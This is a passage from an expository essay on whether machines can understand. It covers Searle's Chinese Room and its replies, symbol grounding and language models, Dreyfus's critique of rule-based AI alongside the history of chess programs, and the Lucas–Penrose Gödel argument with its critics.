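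The weak point in Searle's answer is the step from "I don't understand" to "nothing in me understands". The philosopher Jack Copeland observes that parts of our brains solve the equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole asks us to imagine putting personal questions to the room in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle. The same program might also answer in Korean as somebody else, with different memories, who denied knowing any Chinese. If running the program created a mind that understood Chinese, that mind would not be Searle's, and he could be unaware of what it understood. Philosophers call this version the virtual mind reply.

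Searle had considered the idea of two subsystems in one head, one for English and one for Chinese. He objected that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". His opponents deny this, so he needs an argument for it. He argues that their only reason for believing in a second mind is that the answers are right, and that by such a loose standard his stomach would understand too, since it also processes things according to some describable program. This comparison is weak, because a stomach can't answer questions about a story, such as what the customer would have done if the hamburger had been good. But he is right that good answers alone don't prove that there is a second mind. The systems reply shows only that his ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands.

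### Cameras, neurons and other people

The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see and limbs to act, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle first notes that this gives up the claim that understanding is only symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, a 2025 discussion of the argument, sums up his view of the added equipment as "just more Chinese".

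Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program isn't enough for having beliefs, but thought that the right causal connections with the world might supply what was missing. A connection that passes through a man matching shapes may be the wrong sort, but that doesn't show that every sort is wrong. The man's ignorance seems less relevant when he is inside a robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the robot smashing up much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, unknowingly causes the damage by following his instructions. Nobody would blame him, because the robot's actions aren't his. Its words may not be his either, so the robot reply is stronger than Searle allowed. Its supporters do have to accept, though, that the program isn't enough without the connections.

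The brain simulator reply supposes that the program copies every firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the computer doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see why she does. In place of the computer, Searle imagines a man following instructions to turn valves in a system of water pipes, with one valve for each connection between neurons. The right answers come out, but Searle finds it absurd to say that the man, the pipes or both together understand Chinese. He adds that a computer simulation of understanding doesn't understand anything, just as a simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet.

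Paul and Patricia Churchland agree that the Chinese Room doesn't understand, but they distrust this way of arguing. They imagine somebody who waves a magnet, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Waving a magnet does make such waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for us to see. Water pipes might likewise think too slowly for us to recognise it as thought. Searle's rainstorm example doesn't help him much either, because some imitations do the real job, as an artificial heart does when it pumps blood.

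Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the cells did. You would go on talking just as before, but on Searle's view you would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Searle thinks the chips would lack the brain's causal powers, but he doesn't say what those powers are, beyond comparing what they produce to biological products such as milk. The brain simulator reply doesn't prove that the pattern of firing is enough for understanding, but it shows how heavily Searle relies on our finding that idea absurd.

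According to the other minds reply, we know that other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so we should also credit a computer with understanding if it behaves the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thinks a computer could lack this even if it ran the right program and produced the right output. The distinction is fair, but he then has to explain what we are attributing. In later work he held that a state can be about something, in the full sense, only if it is at least potentially conscious. On that view, whether a computer could grasp meaning depends partly on whether it could be conscious, and the man's failure to follow the Chinese conversation doesn't show whether it could.

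### A mechanism without a mind

Throughout these replies, Searle assumes that a machine could give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it, which Descartes thought impossible. He also assumes that the machine doesn't need understanding to produce the answers. Understanding isn't needed to explain them either, since the program and the machine that runs it account for every symbol that comes out. Searle rejects only the claim that the machine understands. Someone who agrees with him can therefore study how a language model works in as much detail as they like, and expect to explain everything it writes, without thinking that they have described a mind.

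Searle is most explicit about this in answering the combination reply, which puts a simulated brain inside a robot that behaves exactly like a person. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit the robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". By contrast, we credit apes and dogs with mental states because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and because they are made of similar stuff to us.

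But brains have mechanisms too. If neuroscientists could account for everything a dog did by describing its neurons, Searle wouldn't call the dog a dummy, because he thinks that neurons cause mental states. He has to add that running a program doesn't cause them, and he needs the Chinese Room to support that claim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle about evolution that his position also raises. Natural selection works through what animals do, so if something without understanding could behave exactly like something with it, selection could not have favoured understanding over the imitation. This is less damaging than it looks, because understanding may be how brains came to produce flexible behaviour, even if there are other ways to produce it. Similarly, hearts evolved because they pump blood, even though a steel pump might move blood as well as a heart does.

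### A dictionary that leads only to words

Searle says little about how symbols could come to mean something to the system that uses them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad takes this up as a separate question in *The symbol grounding problem* (1990), where he asks how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of depending on meanings in our heads. He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. If you know no Chinese, each definition gives you more words to look up, and the definitions never connect those words to anything outside the dictionary.

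A very small English dictionary has the same fault if it defines "big" as "large", "large" as "big" and "huge" as "very large". A reader who already knows "large" and "very" can learn the other two words, but a reader who knows none of them will only be led from one unknown word to another. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words people must learn in some other way before they can learn the rest from definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) suggests that this other way is almost certainly our ability to use our senses and movements to pick out the things that words stand for.

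*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that Harnad's own solution starts from the senses, with two kinds of representation below the level of symbols. An iconic representation preserves the pattern an object makes on the senses, which lets us tell one thing from another. A categorical representation keeps only the features that show what kind of thing it is. These representations give meaning to a basic set of words, and we can define the rest by combining those words. For example, someone who can recognise birds and the colour pink can learn roughly what a flamingo is from a description.

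Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that linking words to sensory representations connects them only to other things inside the system. We still need to know what makes a sensory representation about birds, and not just a pattern that birds cause. They call the connection between a representation and what it is about in the world referential grounding, and argue that answering Harnad's question requires this connection. They conclude that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. For example, CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, links words to images, but they doubt that its training gives its internal states the function of tracking anything beyond that match.

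### The octopus on the cable

Language models are trained on far more than a dictionary, but their training data is still text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restates the objection for these models: much of what "chair" means to us comes from our experience of the world, and the written word doesn't contain that experience.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the point with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the castaways write about, but it is very good at spotting which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself.

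Bender and Koller thought that the octopus could keep up a casual conversation but couldn't give practical help. It couldn't work out how a castaway might build a coconut catapult or fight off an angry bear with sticks, because it wouldn't know what coconuts, bears or sticks were. They took meaning to be a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that nobody could learn this relation from the words alone.

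Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models now often give plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. This counts heavily against the prediction that a system trained on text would fail when asked for practical help. The comparison isn't perfect, since the octopus has overheard only two people, while a model has been trained on instructions for building all sorts of things and may be repeating advice about bears. We can reduce that worry by asking about combinations of materials that nobody is likely to have written about. A model that reliably gets those right has probably grasped something about how weight, length and stiffness affect what you can do with a stick.

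It doesn't follow that the word "stick" refers to sticks when the model uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT readily explains the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". Searle could say that he might hand out the same explanation in Chinese without knowing that it had anything to do with food. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the octopus story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. Many people will still feel that the octopus's messages mean something only to the people reading them, so the objection never depended on the octopus's failure with the catapult. To answer the objection, we need an account of what would give the messages meaning.

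### What could give a model's words meaning

Several accounts of this exist, and they don't require the system to know that its words have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss only whether a model's states and outputs are about things, and they say this is unlikely to be enough for understanding. But a model could hardly understand its words if they were about nothing.

On one account, a word's meaning is the role it plays in inference. To mean "larger" by "larger" is to be ready to draw conclusions such as this one: if a whale is larger than a horse, then a horse is smaller than a whale. If a system doesn't draw such conclusions, or draws them in one wording and denies them in another, it doesn't mean "larger" by the word. On this account, a model that reasons well enough with a word means what we mean by it, even if the model has no body.

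This account works best for words such as "and" and "if", which don't stand for objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can't explain what most other words mean, since it connects them only to each other, as a dictionary does. For example, a text in an unknown language might show us that seven words follow one another in a repeating cycle, but not whether they are the days of the week or the notes of a scale. A defender can reply that the rest of the text would soon rule out one of these. If it described markets held on one of the seven, for instance, they couldn't be notes. But that helps only a reader who already knows something about markets or music, unless the whole pattern of words fits just one possible world.

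Another account holds that words refer to things through chains of causes. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because what we have heard leads back, through other speakers, to people who have handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that similar chains connect language models to the world. People wrote the training text in response to things around them, and its patterns preserve some of what they were describing. For example, the verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events. By this standard, the octopus may have been referring to coconuts, since the castaways it learned from had seen them.

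On the causal account, a word fails to refer if nothing in its history connects it to the thing. Ants that happen to trace "Paris" in the sand haven't mentioned the city. A model trained on randomly generated strings would have no subject matter, however well it continued them. But causal links are too common to be enough for reference. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, yet we don't usually think smoke makes statements, let alone false ones.

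Many philosophers add a function to allow for mistakes. The function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals with hearts alive. Similarly, some cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of responding to edges. Certain drawings make these cells respond where there is no edge, so they misrepresent the scene. This account combines three of the conditions that Goldstein and Levinstein took from different theories: the state carries information about a thing, the system uses the state because it carries that information, and evolution or learning has given the state that job.

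What job does training give a language model's internal states? Suppose an essay mistakenly says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the job is only to predict the next word, a model that continues the essay by repeating the mistake has done it correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on people's rankings of answers can add another standard. If people rank more accurate answers higher, this training favours internal states that help the model get facts right. When the model then says that the capital is Sydney, it has said something false rather than something meaningless.

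One difficulty is that people reward what they believe to be accurate. If they all share a mistake, training favours it, so perhaps the function of the model's internal states is to track human opinion. The problem is smaller where a computer runs the model's code and checks whether it works, because errors then count against the model regardless of what people believe. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod also objects that it would be odd if a relatively marginal round of training introduced meaning when the model could already write impressively. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that fluency and meaning are separate, since many simple animals have internal states that are about things.

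Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough for meaning. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model may predict better by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Researchers have found internal states that track the game in a model trained only on the moves of a board game. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the same in ordinary language only in limited areas, where the text gives the right kind of guidance.

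If meaning depends on history, then, strangely, two identical models can differ in whether their words mean anything. Suppose someone sets a new model's weights at random and, by chance, they exactly match those of a fully trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the new model's states are about nothing, because no training selected them for any job, although even brief training would begin to change that. The two models would give the same answers with the same probabilities, and we would explain each answer by the same calculation. So on this account, the difference in meaning can't help us predict what either model will say next. It can help explain how the trained model came to have weights that work so well, which the other model got by luck.

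## The objection that skill and intuition do not follow rules

Searle allowed that a program might answer every question as well as a person does, but other critics thought this impossible. In their view, people who are good at chess or conversation aren't applying rules, so a machine that can only apply rules will never match them. Their claim is mainly about producing skilled behaviour, which they think a machine can't do as well as we can without our kind of understanding. Understanding here means being able to use something.

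### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing discussed an early version of this claim, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. Nobody can write rules that tell a person what to do in every situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty signal might show both at once. We could add a rule to stop when that happens, but in some cases stopping could cause trouble too. Turing agreed that a complete set of such rules is impossible, but not that people therefore can't be machines.

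According to the argument, people would be machines if they had a complete set of rules to live by, but they have no such rules, so they aren't machines. This conclusion doesn't follow, just as Rex's not being a poodle doesn't show that he isn't a dog.

Turing suspected that people miss the mistake because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is an instruction that a person can be aware of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to someone's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". If we restate the argument in terms of laws of behaviour, its logic improves, because a thing that obeyed no such laws would not be a machine. But then we have no reason to believe that people lack such laws, since we can only look for them by observation and can never say that we have looked long enough to rule them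 out.

Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict its output for a number they hadn't tried. The program followed exact rules, so our failure to find the rules behind someone's behaviour is poor evidence that there are none.

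### What a chess master notices

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much more detailed case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He wrote it for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had done some of the earliest work on artificial intelligence. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in October 1960 the chess program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

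Chess programs of the time looked ahead through possible moves and replies. If each player has about 30 legal moves, there are about 900 ways to play one move each and about 810,000 ways to play two moves each. A program therefore needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which moves to ignore. Simon believed that chess masters used very good heuristics, mostly without noticing, and that researchers could discover them by asking players to think aloud.

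Dreyfus examined one of these records. The player first notices that his opponent's rook is undefended. He then works through the moves: if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and win the rook. Dreyfus calls noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out". He doubts that the player found the rook by counting out rapidly and unconsciously. He asks why unconscious counting, if it works so well, doesn't continue until the best move comes to mind, and why, if it works badly, the player would change to a slow, conscious version of the same thing.

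This is a good reason to think that a master's glance at a position isn't just hurried counting, but the glance could still be some other kind of computation. It would be sensible for a machine, too, to use a quick, rough method to choose what to look at, followed by a slow, careful one.

Dreyfus explained zeroing in by fringe consciousness, one of three human abilities he thought programs lacked. Fringe consciousness is our marginal awareness of things we aren't attending to. We may notice a clock's ticking only when it stops. The front of a familiar house looks thicker than a mere façade because we are dimly aware of the rooms behind it. Similarly, a chess master's marginal awareness of pieces all over the board can make one corner look promising.

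People solving problems also tell the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that solved logic problems by first making a plan that left out unimportant details. This required separating the operations that made important changes to a formula from those that did not. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had sorted the twelve operations, eight as essential and four as inessential, before the program ran. He thought this sorting was the part that took insight.

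The last is tolerance of ambiguity, which lets us understand a sentence well enough for our purposes without making its meaning completely precise. A chess player also needs it to judge when a piece is in danger. That depends on what attacks and defends the piece, who is ahead, and whether capturing it would allow a forced checkmate. Some of these depend on whether other pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argues that a program must either use a crude definition of danger or reason in a circle, whereas a player makes the idea only as precise as the decision requires. But a program can also start with a rough estimate and improve it, as the square-root method described earlier does by using each answer to find a better one.

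### Knowing more than we can tell

Dreyfus took Michael Polanyi's idea that the background affects what we see. Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that we have but can't put into words, and summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but you probably couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

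Dreyfus gives cycling as another example in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A cyclist who starts to fall can stay upright by steering along a series of curves, each with a curvature inversely proportional to the square of the speed. At twice the speed, the curve needs to be only a quarter as sharp. Few cyclists have heard of this rule, and Dreyfus sees no reason to think that they follow it unconsciously. The rule describes what they do, much as equations describe the orbits of planets even though the planets don't solve them.

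The example supports Dreyfus's point that an accurate description of a skill need not be a set of instructions inside the skilled person. But it also shows that a rule can exist even when the skilled person can't state it, since somebody who studied bicycles worked this one out. Dreyfus accepted that linguists had done something similar for grammar by stating many of the rules that separate well-formed sentences from badly formed ones. He doubted that anyone could do it for the way we use sentences in real situations.

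In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus adds an account of how people acquire skills, which he credits to his brother Stuart. A beginner at chess follows rules, such as those about the value of the pieces. With experience, the player starts to see weaknesses that depend on the whole position, and then learns to judge a position by what matters for a chosen goal. A master may need only a few seconds to see, for example, that White must attack on the king's side. The right move simply occurs to a grandmaster, who usually checks it before playing. Some researchers replied that experts must still be using the beginner's rules unconsciously. Dreyfus compares this to saying that everyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels now rides on invisible ones.

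### What follows from the master's glance

Dreyfus's observations support the claim that a chess master's intuition doesn't consist in consciously following rules. Players' own reports are good evidence for this. Simon could accept it, since he thought the rules were mostly unconscious.

The reports show only that the master can't write the rules down. To support the stronger claim that nobody can, Dreyfus adds an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, which resembles Ryle's regress. To apply a rule, we must recognise that we are in the kind of situation it covers. If that recognition takes another rule, we need a further rule for applying that one, and so on. A computer avoids the regress because at the lowest level it simply responds to definite data, such as holes in a punched card. Dreyfus replies that everyday life doesn't come to us as definite data.

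A list of which piece stands on which square, plus a few facts about earlier moves, does describe a chess position completely, however. The argument is much stronger for another of Dreyfus's examples, betting on horses. We usually consider a horse's age, jockey and past results, but on a particular day it might matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody could list in advance everything that might matter, which is a serious practical objection to writing rules by hand for everyday life.

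But even if nobody can write the rules down, an algorithm might still play as well as a master, because a machine might acquire a suitable procedure by training. Turing had already said that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. Dreyfus himself accepted in 1965 that, given enough memory and time, a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain. He thought this hopeless in practice, and added that the computer would be processing facts about brain chemistry, not the facts about the chessboard that the brain was dealing with. Some philosophers have used Gödel's theorem to argue for a limit on all algorithms, but observing chess players can't establish such a limit.

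### How the predictions turned out

No computer became chess champion within Simon's ten years. In 1972 Dreyfus rated the best program as at most a weak club player. By then a program called MacHack had beaten Dreyfus, a self-described rank amateur. But he thought that it had stopped improving and that this was to be expected of a digital computer.

Dreyfus was wrong about chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them using features that people had largely chosen. Dreyfus could correctly say that no human plays this way, but he had also expected such programs to remain weak.

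Dreyfus did better on language and common sense. He had quoted the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's example of a child who finds his toy box: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel thought that no imaginable program could work this out, and that giving a computer a universal encyclopedia was a fantasy. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to write down the millions of facts that everyone takes for granted, and in 1992 Dreyfus predicted that it would fail. Programs now handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's easily, so his claim about all imaginable programs was false. But Dreyfus was broadly right about the method, because these programs are language models, which learned from text instead of from a hand-written store of common sense.

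By 1992 Dreyfus regarded building general intelligence from facts and rules as a dead end. He welcomed neural networks because they learned from examples without being given rules, but he thought they were probably just getting their "deserved chance to fail". He tells a story about an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus concluded that a network needs much of our common sense before it will generalise as we do.

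### Learning to judge a position

The same book describes a backgammon program that suited his account of skill better than anything before it. The program used reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trying things and receiving a score. Dreyfus explains the method with a device that has to find the shortest route across a city. For each junction, the device learns a "value", which is the shortest distance from there to the destination. Suppose a junction is two miles from the next one, whose value is currently ten miles. The first junction then gets a value of twelve miles. If the device later finds a seven-mile route from the second junction to the destination, it reduces the first junction's value to nine the next time it passes. It needs no map, because at each junction it can choose the road whose length plus the value of the next junction is smallest.

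In backgammon, the value of a position is how well a player can expect to do from there. The program learned these values by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, without any expert telling it which positions were good. It came to play as well as a good human tournament player. Dreyfus thought this fitted how people acquire skills, since experts can usually judge a situation quickly without being able to explain how.

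Chess followed in 2017, when DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which began with only the rules and learned by playing itself. Given a position, its neural network estimates who will win and which moves are worth examining. The program then looks ahead, mostly along those moves, so in Dreyfus's terms it "zeroes in" before "counting out". It beat the strongest conventional program of the time, although it examined tens of thousands of positions a second and its opponent examined tens of millions.

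In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to choose chess moves without searching ahead, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. They trained it on the judgements of a conventional program that does search, so its training still relied on search. Once trained, however, it chose moves using only something like a master's ability to judge a position at a glance.

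These programs support part of Dreyfus's account of skill. Strong play can come from a judgement of the whole position that is developed through long experience, without anyone having written it as rules. The programs don't show that a master's brain works the same way, and they provide no evidence about fringe consciousness, since nobody has shown that a network experiences one part of the board as background to another. Dreyfus also asked in 1992 whether a chess network would turn out to have found features that masters think about, such as an unbalanced pawn structure. If so, the network would have something closer to a theory of chess than he expected.

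The programs do refute the limit Dreyfus drew in 1965, when he said that matching these human abilities would take machines "of an entirely different sort" from digital computers, because neural networks run on digital computers. Dreyfus could reply that the computer only simulates a network, as it might simulate the weather, and that the network itself manipulates no symbols. But the simulation itself plays chess. Its arithmetic, written out in full, is something like Turing's laws of behaviour, but a player who read every number would not find a rule of conduct to use at the board.

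### Bodies and caring

Another reason Dreyfus expected a limit is that reinforcement learning needs a score. The rules of a game supply one, but life has no agreed score. People sense directly whether they are acting appropriately through their needs, desires and emotions, which Dreyfus thought might depend on having a vulnerable biological body and growing up in a culture.

A chess program needn't dread losing, as a chess master may. Turing had built a simple machine that learned from rewards and punishments, and he noted that his definitions of these didn't assume the machine had feelings. A reward was just a signal that made the machine more likely to repeat what it had done. Ordinary conversation has no score, but developers use people's rankings of a model's answers as a partial substitute. These people have bodies and care about things, so Dreyfus could say that the standard still comes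 from creatures like us. But he had also argued that the learning device itself must share enough of our concerns and structure to generalise as we do. Language models generalise as we do over a wide range of everyday subjects without having a human body.

Dreyfus discusses a pair of sentences that Lenat collected: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." We take "it" to be the dog, but if the second sentence were "She pressed her nose against it," we would take "it" to be the window. Dreyfus thought we understand this by imagining how we would feel and move in Mary's place. People may well do it that way, but language models get such sentences right too, so it isn't the only way to reach the answer.

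A television programme about artificial intelligence set Dreyfus's objections against Lenat's claims. In it, someone argued that intelligence doesn't need a body, citing Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Madeleine had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair and couldn't use her hands to read braille, but she acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had a body, feelings and skill in dealing with people. His reply was fair, because Madeleine had both a body and the books, so her case couldn't show whether the books alone would have been enough. A language model trained only on text is a better test, although people with bodies wrote the text.

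Dreyfus's worry about changing circumstances has more force against the game-playing programs. If we tell a chess master that the aim is now to lose all one's pieces, the master can start adapting immediately. AlphaZero's network would keep favouring positions that are good in ordinary chess until somebody retrained it. A language model can take account of a new instruction without further training, so not all trained networks have this weakness.

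Caring may still matter for a machine's understanding, in another sense of the word. Dreyfus borrows an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described a society in which giving back an identical present at once is an insult. The return gift has to be different and come later, and people who grew up there can tell when the moment is right. A language model might advise a visitor well on what to give and when, which would be evidence that it understands in the sense of being able to use what it knows. But the model has no friendships to lose by getting it wrong. If understanding an insult includes knowing how it feels to receive one, giving good advice isn't enough for that kind of understanding.

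## Mathematical insight, Gödel's theorem and machine proofs

Dreyfus argued from what skilled people notice and feel, while the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem. They held that for any computer program, mathematicians can see the truth of some statement the program could never prove, so mathematical insight can't consist in following an algorithm. This is a claim about what a machine could produce. Understanding here means grasping how things connect, and especially seeing why a statement must be true.

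### What Gödel proved

In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) credits the mathematician David Hilbert with defining a proof as a list of statements in an exact notation. Each statement either is an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, as B follows from A and "if A then B". The notation, axioms and rules make up a formal system.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem. It applies to any formal system that meets three conditions: a computer could check whether something is a proof in the system, the system can prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers, and it is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation. For every such system, there is a statement of arithmetic that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

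Gödel's construction starts by giving every formula a number. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, we can code "0 = 0" as 2^1 × 3^2 × 5^1, which is 90, and anyone can recover the formula by factorising 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number too. For any two numbers, the claim that the first codes a proof of the formula coded by the second is then a claim about arithmetic, which F can settle by calculation.

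Gödel used this to build a sentence, G, which means that no number codes a proof of G in F. A sentence can't quote itself in full, because the quotation would be shorter than the sentence, but it can describe how to construct itself. An English version, adapted from one by the philosopher W. V. Quine, is: "has no proof in F when it follows its own quotation" has no proof in F when it follows its own quotation. Writing the quoted phrase after its own quotation produces that same sentence.

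Suppose F proved G. Some number would code the proof, and F could prove this by calculation, so F would also prove that G has a proof. That is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true, because G means only that F has no proof of G.

Gödel's proof of the other half of the theorem, that F can't disprove G either, needed a condition slightly stronger than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more complicated sentence for which consistency is enough. F can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent F can't do. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

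### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas gave the argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some algorithm could produce exactly the arithmetical statements that a mathematician could, in principle, prove.
2. Then these statements are exactly the theorems of some formal system, F.
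3. F is consistent, because the mathematician's methods of proof never lead to anything false.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F can't prove its sentence G.
5. But the mathematician can see that G is true, because G follows from the consistency of F.
6. So the mathematician can prove a statement that F can't, which contradicts step 2.
7. So no algorithm produces everything the mathematician could prove, and mathematical insight isn't computable.

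Penrose concluded that some physical process in the brain must be impossible for a computer to simulate, and he looked for it in quantum physics.

Most critics reject step 5. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. It isn't enough for F to be consistent, as step 3 claims.

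Mathematicians do know that some systems are consistent, or at least have very good reasons to believe it. They prove that elementary arithmetic is consistent by using set theory, a stronger system, but a computer can check that proof too. They also can't always see whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built arithmetic on axioms he thought evident. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him, showing that the axioms lead to a contradiction about the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. A system that captured everything a mathematician could ever prove would be far more complicated than Frege's, and its consistency would be much harder to see.

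Lucas tried to avoid this problem by requiring anyone who claims that a particular machine is equal to a human mind to say whether the machine is consistent. If it isn't, it can prove that 2 + 2 = 5, so it is a poor model of a mathematician. If it is, Lucas can assert its Gödel sentence, but only by relying on his opponent's word that the machine is consistent. If we gave the machine the same information as a new axiom, it could prove the sentence too. Lucas would answer that the machine with the new axiom is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. That is true, but he again needs somebody to tell him that the new machine is consistent.

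### Turing, Putnam and Feferman

Turing had already discussed what he called the mathematical objection in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has limits, but wrote that "it has only been stated, without any sort of proof" that the human intellect has none. He added that we often give wrong answers ourselves, even if we feel superior when a machine gives one. He also argued that a person who outdoes one machine hasn't outdone all of them at once, since there may be a cleverer one.

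Turing had also said, in a 1947 lecture, that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent. This weakens step 2, because Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, not what a program can assert if it guesses, sometimes makes mistakes and corrects them later. Such a program can assert that F is consistent and that G is true, just as a mathematician can, and either might be wrong.

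Hilary Putnam gave the standard reply in *Minds and Machines* in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper, in answer to an earlier version of the argument. Suppose a machine, T, can prove exactly what Putnam can. He can show that if T is consistent, a certain sentence is true, but T can show this too. T can't prove the sentence itself, and neither can Putnam unless he can prove that T is consistent, which he thought unlikely if T is very complicated. On this reply, a person could be equivalent to a computer program without being able to recognise the program as their own or know that it is reliable.

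The logician Solomon Feferman reviewed Penrose's second book in 1995. He corrected several technical errors but thought the argument had a more general weakness. Even if a formal system could reproduce everything mathematicians prove, it wouldn't describe how they find their proofs, which involves analogy, trial and error, and a good deal of intuition. Feferman agreed with Penrose that understanding is essential to mathematics but denied that Gödel's theorem settles whether understanding is computable.

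Feferman later argued that being a formal system and surpassing every formal system are not the only options. Mathematicians follow the rule of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. A formal system applies this rule only to properties it can express in its fixed notation, but mathematicians are ready to apply it to any property they may later learn to define. So they might follow a few fixed rules without their theorems ever forming one fixed system. The same could be true of a computer that acquires new concepts from what it reads.

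### Penrose's revised argument

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose also gave a version meant to work without first establishing that F is consistent. Suppose that I am F, in the sense that F captures every method of proof I find beyond doubt. I also find it beyond doubt that my methods lead only to truths. So if I am F, everything F proves is true, and so is everything provable in F*, the system formed by adding "I am F" to F as an axiom. Because F* proves only truths, it is consistent, and its Gödel sentence is true. But I worked this out using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F, and F* contains both. So F* can prove its own Gödel sentence, which no consistent system of this kind can do. Penrose concludes that I am not F, whatever F may be.

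Penrose's revised argument is cleverer than the original because the belief in consistency now comes from my trust in my own reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that this trust leads to a contradiction whether or not I am a machine. The sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence" shows the problem. Suppose I am certain that I am only ever certain of truths. If I became certain of the sentence, it would have to be true, and then I wouldn't be certain of it. So I never will be certain of it. But that is what the sentence means, so I have just proved it and am now certain of it, which is a contradiction. Chalmers suggests giving up the assumption that we can be certain of our own soundness, and without it Penrose's revised argument fails too.

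Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems in arithmetic that no human could ever solve. He hoped the first was true but didn't think his theorem proved it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Gödel argument concerns statements that a given system cannot prove, but mathematicians spend most of their time looking for proofs that a standard system allows. In 2026 computers overtook them at this. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September that people were no longer the world's main provers of theorems. Two months later a mathematician and a language model proved the most famous open conjecture in mathematics.

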